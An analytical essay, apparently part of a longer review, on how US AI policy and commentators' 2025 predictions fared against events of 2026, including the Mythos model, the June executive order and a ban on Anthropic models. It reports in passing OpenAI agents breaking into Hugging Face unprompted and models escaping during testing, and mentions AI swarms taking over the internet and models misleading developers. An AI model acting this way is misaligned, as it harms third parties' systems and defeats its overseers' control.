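Critics who wanted America to win found other faults in the strategy. *Trump's AI Action Plan is a distraction*, an essay from July 2025, objected that the administration was cutting the research that had produced the American lead. The cancelled National Science Foundation grants that Raj Korpan complained about are an example. Such cuts would do little harm to this year's models but could matter a great deal in ten years, especially if AI needs new ideas more than bigger data centers.

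Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, also accepted the goal. In *The missing half of Trump's AI strategy*, a Washington Examiner essay, Etzioni (2026) called the president's challenge to American companies to build better products and compete worldwide "a healthy start". The essay opens with Chinese restrictions that better products alone would not have prevented. In late June 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted dozens of Chinese companies, China put ten American firms on its export control list and barred nearly fifty from government contracts.

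### Evidence that would change minds

Each premise of the race argument makes some predictions, although few of the columnists said what would persuade them to give it up.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The winner gains lasting power | The leader's advantage grows as AI does more of the research | Rivals keep matching each new model within months |
| Safety rules slow American companies | Companies postpone training because of tests or reports | Companies covered by California's law keep to their schedules, or accidents delay them more than tests do |
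| China will not slow down | Chinese companies release models after tests show them to be dangerous | Beijing holds back a valuable model, or lets outsiders check its data centers |

The answer also depends on which safety measure a columnist has in mind. Tests and reports appear to slow American companies so little that China's response hardly matters. A long pause, or the industry-wide slowdown that the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed in September 2026, could erase the whole lead if China did not take part. Supporters of those measures therefore need a way to verify that China is taking part. Alexander mentioned that safety advocates were already proposing to fit advanced chips with tags that let governments track where the chips are and how people use them. The tags would help inspectors monitor a pause and, until there is one, help American officials catch chip smugglers.

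## Did the change last? The 2025 readings against the events of 2026

In the spring of 2026 the White House held back a leading American model, a decision that anyone who accepts the race argument should object to. In April Anthropic gave its new Mythos model to only about 50 companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When Anthropic wanted to raise the number to 120, the White House opposed the plan on security grounds.

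Over the next five months the administration planned a review of new models, dropped the plan, and revived it in a weaker form. It also forced two Anthropic models offline for a few weeks. In September Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. These events test what columnists said in 2025 about the Paris speech and the Action Plan.

### The planned review

The White House had little legal basis for restricting Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for deciding when to block one, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, called the arrangement "informal" and "highly improvised".

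In early May, The New York Times reported that officials were discussing an executive order that might create a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Fortune (2026) described the change as a "head-spinning policy pirouette", and Tina Nguyen of The Verge wrote that the administration had "pulled a 180".

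In his May column for Platformer, Casey Newton compared the new plan with Vance's line in Paris about hand-wringing, David Sacks's complaint about a "doomer industrial complex" and Howard Lutnick's promise that safety standards would no longer limit innovators. He thought the officials' sneering had turned into something like "a mild panic". The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, while other officials were trying to remove Anthropic's models from government because of a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Newton concluded that the safety concerns had been justified all along and said he would "settle for the administration taking them seriously now".

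Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, the company whose model had caused the change. He also claimed more than his evidence supported, because officials' fear of one model's skill at hacking does not mean they had accepted every concern raised at Bletchley. He recognized that a review could be abused, for instance to block models the administration considered "woke".

The Week summarized Nguyen's three reasons for the reversal: Mythos had alarmed security officials, other countries had begun to write their own AI rules, and Sacks had lost his job as AI adviser in March, which left Silicon Valley with one fewer way to reach Trump. The last reason soon looked doubtful, because Sacks could still call the president.

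Mike Masnick was less pleased than Newton. In Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), he accused Trump of tearing down a useful institution and then rebuilding it in "a much sloppier, worse version". Under Biden, specialists at a standards agency had run voluntary tests, with no enforcement power. Now officials were discussing putting intelligence agencies in charge. Masnick especially enjoyed the embarrassment of the investor Marc Andreessen, who had compared Biden's approach to tyranny and backed Trump partly to escape it. Masnick called Biden's policy "kinda meh", but he quoted Ball's judgment that federal policy on frontier models was heading in a worse direction than under Biden.

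Masnick treated a plan as nearly settled when officials were still discussing it. The order Trump eventually signed gave no agency the power to reject a model. But Masnick's fear that security officials would decide which models people could use seemed much more justified after what happened to Anthropic in June.

Parmy Olson also doubted that Washington was fit to oversee AI. She objected that the proposed working group would include technology executives, who could then write the rules meant to govern them. In Olson (2026), *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*, she agreed that AI badly needed government oversight but argued that Britain was better placed than the United States to provide it. Her complaint about executives was only half right, since they soon disagreed with each other about whether there should be a review at all.

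### The cancelled signing and the June order

Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch him sign the order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony while some were on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had phoned Trump to object. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary tests would work like a licensing system and that a later president could easily make them compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order.

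The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) noted that the draft deferred so much to the industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet it "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". Trump's supporters were divided. That same week, more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, had published a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figures should be treated with some caution.

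Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a secret benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA director to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

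| | Biden's order, 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Duty to report | Voluntary | Voluntary, with an explicit bar on licensing |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The most advanced | Those above a secret threshold of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access up to 90 days before release | Access up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
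| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |

Most of the June order is about defending computers. It set up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and it promised better tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It does not contain the word "safety" or mention biological weapons or loss of human control. Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also brings "new national security considerations". He promised to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance".

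Reactions to the order depended on what people compared it with. The Atlantic, as quoted in The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*, called it "relatively toothless" because most large developers had already agreed to let the government test their models. But it saw some significance in the president acting on AI at all, after he had signaled to the companies that he would stay out of their way. It said his AI policies had been "inconsistent, if not incoherent" almost since he returned to office. Politico described the order as a "sea change" in Washington's willingness to tighten oversight. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, replied that the Biden administration had been doing voluntary tests before release. He was right about the tests, but Biden had also required companies to report their own results, and Trump did not restore that requirement.

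NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) disagreed both with those who saw a reversal and with those who saw Trump borrowing from Biden. It argued that Trump had ruled out a Food and Drug Administration for AI but had also created what a mandatory system would need. If a later Congress wanted to make the tests compulsory, it would already have a benchmark, a threshold and an agency that had used them. Sacks had worried about this possibility when he lobbied against the draft.

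Some also doubted that the government could carry out the order. Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) thought it offered "performative reassurances" and would do little to change when companies release models. The administration had cut the budget of the agency that protects civilian networks from hackers, and its new technology recruitment program, which was supposed to find more cybersecurity staff, had brought in ten people.

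Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* (2026) that the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable, had shifted, and that doing nothing was no longer really an option. The cancelled signing supports him in a way, because Sacks and his allies got the order postponed and weakened, but Trump still signed it within two weeks.

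### The block on Anthropic and the July petition

Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban kept both models offline for everyone until 30 June. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the administration had to use export-control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

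Biden had never made a company withdraw a model, and his order gave him no procedure for doing so. The Trump administration had revoked the order's reporting requirement because it was burdensome, but forcing a withdrawal was far more burdensome and came with less warning.

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman called this the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a petition by AI workers to "pace the frontier" and "buy time to address emerging risks", which had 1,224 signatures by the time Semafor reported on it. Zuckerberg disagreed in The Wall Street Journal, arguing that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". He was surprised by how much of the discussion was about doom.

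Trump seemed undecided about restricting AI. "We're looking at controls," he said on 29 July (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). He thought the industry was "freewheeling a little bit" but did not want to restrict it so much that America came second to China.

### Trump's refusal in September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei warned in a long essay that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

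Trump rejected the idea at once. "It's a hoax," he said in a phone call that Jensen Huang took on stage at a conference two days later. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

Sacks made nearly the opposite accusation, saying he suspected the companies of regulatory capture. Executives who seek rules to enrich themselves can't also be risking ruin by doing so, but both accusations led to the same policy. Sacks also told the companies they were free to slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei had already argued that one company's restraint does little if its rivals continue.

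Vance had hardly changed his argument since Paris. According to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026), he called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans "should not be scared". His tone may have been a little more cautious. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) described a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans might copy as they looked for a future after Trump, and Galbraith clearly did not think the skepticism was sincere.

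Most of the columns that followed were hostile to Trump, but for different reasons. In *Trump's Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn't Even Good for AI* (2026), Kate Aronoff of The New Republic argued that Trump's "wildly permissive attitude" was bad for the environment, public health and the companies themselves. She also mentioned "our collective survival", but only in parentheses and after a "maybe". Her priorities were close to those of the critics who had attacked the Action Plan as a gift to industry, though by 2026 even a writer with those priorities thought extinction worth mentioning.

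Carl Leubsdorf, a former Washington bureau chief of The Dallas Morning News, wrote mainly about the election. In *Trump's adamant AI stance*, Leubsdorf (2026) argued that Trump was on the wrong side of "the year's hottest issue", both on substance and politically. Trump had told the United Nations that people should say "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Two days later he met Xi Jinping and ignored a plea from 17 Democratic senators to seek a deal on slowing AI. Xi, by contrast, said that AI "must be kept under human control". Leubsdorf also quoted the conservative columnist Peggy Noonan, who called Trump's stand "a blunder for the ages" because he was betting that nothing would go wrong while he was president.

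Leubsdorf's column combined opposition to data centers with fear of AI itself. Many of his examples were of the first kind, such as the Republican governor of Texas ordering a moratorium on new data centers, which voters may oppose over electricity bills without worrying about rogue machines. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had better evidence of the second kind. It cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and another in which 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Vance and Sacks had spent a year and a half promoting the theory that the warnings were a trick to win favorable rules. If the polls are right, they had not convinced most voters.

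Not everyone thought Trump was at fault. Sharp (2026), in the newsletter essay *Some of All Fears*, granted that anxiety about AI was rational but called the previous ten days of conversation about it "absurd and irresponsible". The administration blamed effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible and includes many people who work on AI risk. Critics quoted in Forlini (2026), *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, called this a distraction from the public's growing concern.

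### October and November

Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September. Aronoff summed up the result in the headline of her next column, Aronoff (2026), *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*. Sasha Abramsky of The Nation thought that ignoring warnings from inside the industry might turn out to be the president's "most asinine legacy", in Abramsky (2026), *Trump Is Trusting Tech Companies to Self-Police AI. What Could Go Wrong?*

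Yet on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By mid-November an administration task force had examined AI systems that carry out cyberattacks without human instructions and considered reporting standards for critical industries, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026).

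Between those two dates the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Leubsdorf had expected AI to hurt them, but he also described inflation and a war with Iran as damaging to the party, so their defeat doesn't show that AI hurt them. The newsletter Transformer, which had called Trump's position politically toxic, wrote afterwards that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

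### Was safety finished?

Timothy B. Lee wrote in a February 2025 headline that the world was giving up on AI safety. As a prediction about what politicians would discuss, this proved wrong within fifteen months. By September 2026 Bernie Sanders had proposed a pause in AI development, Barack Obama and Kamala Harris had called for federal action, and Trump was often denying that there was a problem.

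The claim was more accurate as a description of the law. As Garekar noted in September 2026, the United States still had no AI-specific safety law. Oversight had returned, but the June order left companies free to refuse a review. Officials could examine Mythos in April because Anthropic had chosen to share it, which supports the charge of negligence Newton made after Paris. If a less cautious company had built the model first, the government might have learned of its abilities from an attack.

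The pessimists of 2025 look most accurate on international cooperation. Xi's remark about human control gave Trump an opening in September, and he did not take it. A single remark is weak evidence of what China would have agreed to, but Trump does not seem to have tried to find out.

Mowshowitz made the most specific prediction, that any later action by Washington would probably follow a crisis and be based on poor information. The ban on Anthropic's models closely fits that prediction. It followed a sudden scare, the government had no procedure for it, and officials reversed it after 18 days.

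### Was security the new safety?

Miles Brundage's suggestion that security was "the new safety" held up well at first. The government disparaged safety for a year and a half, then cited security when it wanted to review models again. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy described the June order almost as Brundage might have hoped, as a way to govern AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security and procurement. Mark MacCarthy was also right that officials could protect useful testing by dropping the word "safety".

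But the new word affected what the government would test and who would do the testing. The NSA decides which models the June order covers, based only on their hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus would not qualify, although Biden's order had listed that danger first. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements. In May, though, the intelligence agencies were already competing with the Commerce Department for control of testing, and CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to the classified information that would help them assess risks. The 2025 claim that only the name had changed is hard to reconcile with the work moving to a spy agency.

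Nearly everyone had predicted the kind of risk Mythos poses, which weakens Newton's reading of it as a victory for the safety framing. Biden's order mentioned automated cyberattacks, MacCarthy included them among the real risks he wanted to separate from science fiction, and the Action Plan directed CAISI to test for them. A model that is dangerous because people could use it to attack computers also fits Vance's comparison of AI to a saber quite well.

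The July incident is a better test, because nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack another company. The government reacted more slowly than it had to Mythos, which was followed by an executive order in less than two months. After OpenAI's disclosure, Trump talked about controls, but in September he insisted that robots were "not going to be taking over the world", and news of a task force looking at autonomous attacks did not come until November. By that measure, the security argument moved the government much faster than the argument about control.

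Even so, the task force's interest suggests that the two can overlap. Officials who would not discuss machines escaping human control were willing to discuss such machines as a source of cyberattacks. Amodei had tried roughly the same approach after Paris, when he counted loss of control among AI's security risks. It may work only for failures that look like hacking, because a cybersecurity agency would have nothing to investigate if a model quietly misled its developers.

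### The case that dominance never gave way

A skeptic could say that this account exaggerates a minor correction. Trump cancelled the first signing because he thought the order might slow the race with China. The version he signed was voluntary, and he promised "global AI dominance" in its opening section. When industry leaders later asked him to slow them down, he refused. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains the connection between these decisions. If American technological primacy is itself a matter of national security, the administration can oppose any slowdown as a danger to the country. On this reading, security never competed with dominance, and the June order merely protected American networks so that the race could continue.

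The ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the main problem for this view, since a government that cared only about winning would hardly have shut down two of its best models. The skeptic can reply that the ban formally applied to foreigners, and that keeping advanced technology from them is part of the dominance framing. But Commerce imposed the ban on friendly countries as well as rivals, and American customers lost access too. At that moment officials were more worried about what the models could do than about who was ahead.

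The best explanation of the year is probably that the safety and dominance framings governed different decisions. Security officials could delay a particular model when it frightened them. But nobody who worried about AI, including the people who ran most of the leading laboratories, could persuade Trump to slow the industry as a whole. Columnists who called the policy incoherent were right about how it looked from month to month, but Trump's position on overall speed in September 2026 was much the same as the one Vance had taken in Paris.

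### Wildeford's forecast

Peter Wildeford wrote his *Ten Takes* in the week of the Paris summit, when many people thought concern about AI safety had become obsolete. He warned that large changes of mood often lead people to overcorrect and give recent events too much weight. He expected the consensus to be "quite different" again in 2026.

He was right, although the forecast was easy to satisfy. He gave no probability and did not say what would count as a different consensus, and opinion about a fast-moving technology usually changes. Still, he published the forecast in a week when several better-known writers were announcing the end of something, and it has proved more accurate than their headlines.

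He also compared AI with the Covid pandemic, when people first dismissed the threat, then predicted that society would change forever, and were wrong both times. He expected opinion about AI to settle between the extremes too. The June order looks like such a compromise, since it is weaker than Biden's rules but stronger than having none. By September, however, the two sides were further apart than they had been in Paris, with the head of a leading AI company warning of a disaster within a year and the president calling it a hoax.

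Wildeford had also asked for evaluations, thresholds and response plans, and had complained that several countries were creating AI safety institutes without giving them new resources. Under the June order, the United States has an evaluation and a threshold. The response is to give trusted partners early access to a dangerous model so that they can repair their systems before criminals get a similar one. This is a sensible plan for software flaws if the agencies have enough staff to carry it out. It would not help with a model that had already escaped from its developer. Neither would the 30-day review, because OpenAI's models escaped during testing, before the company was ready to release them to anyone.
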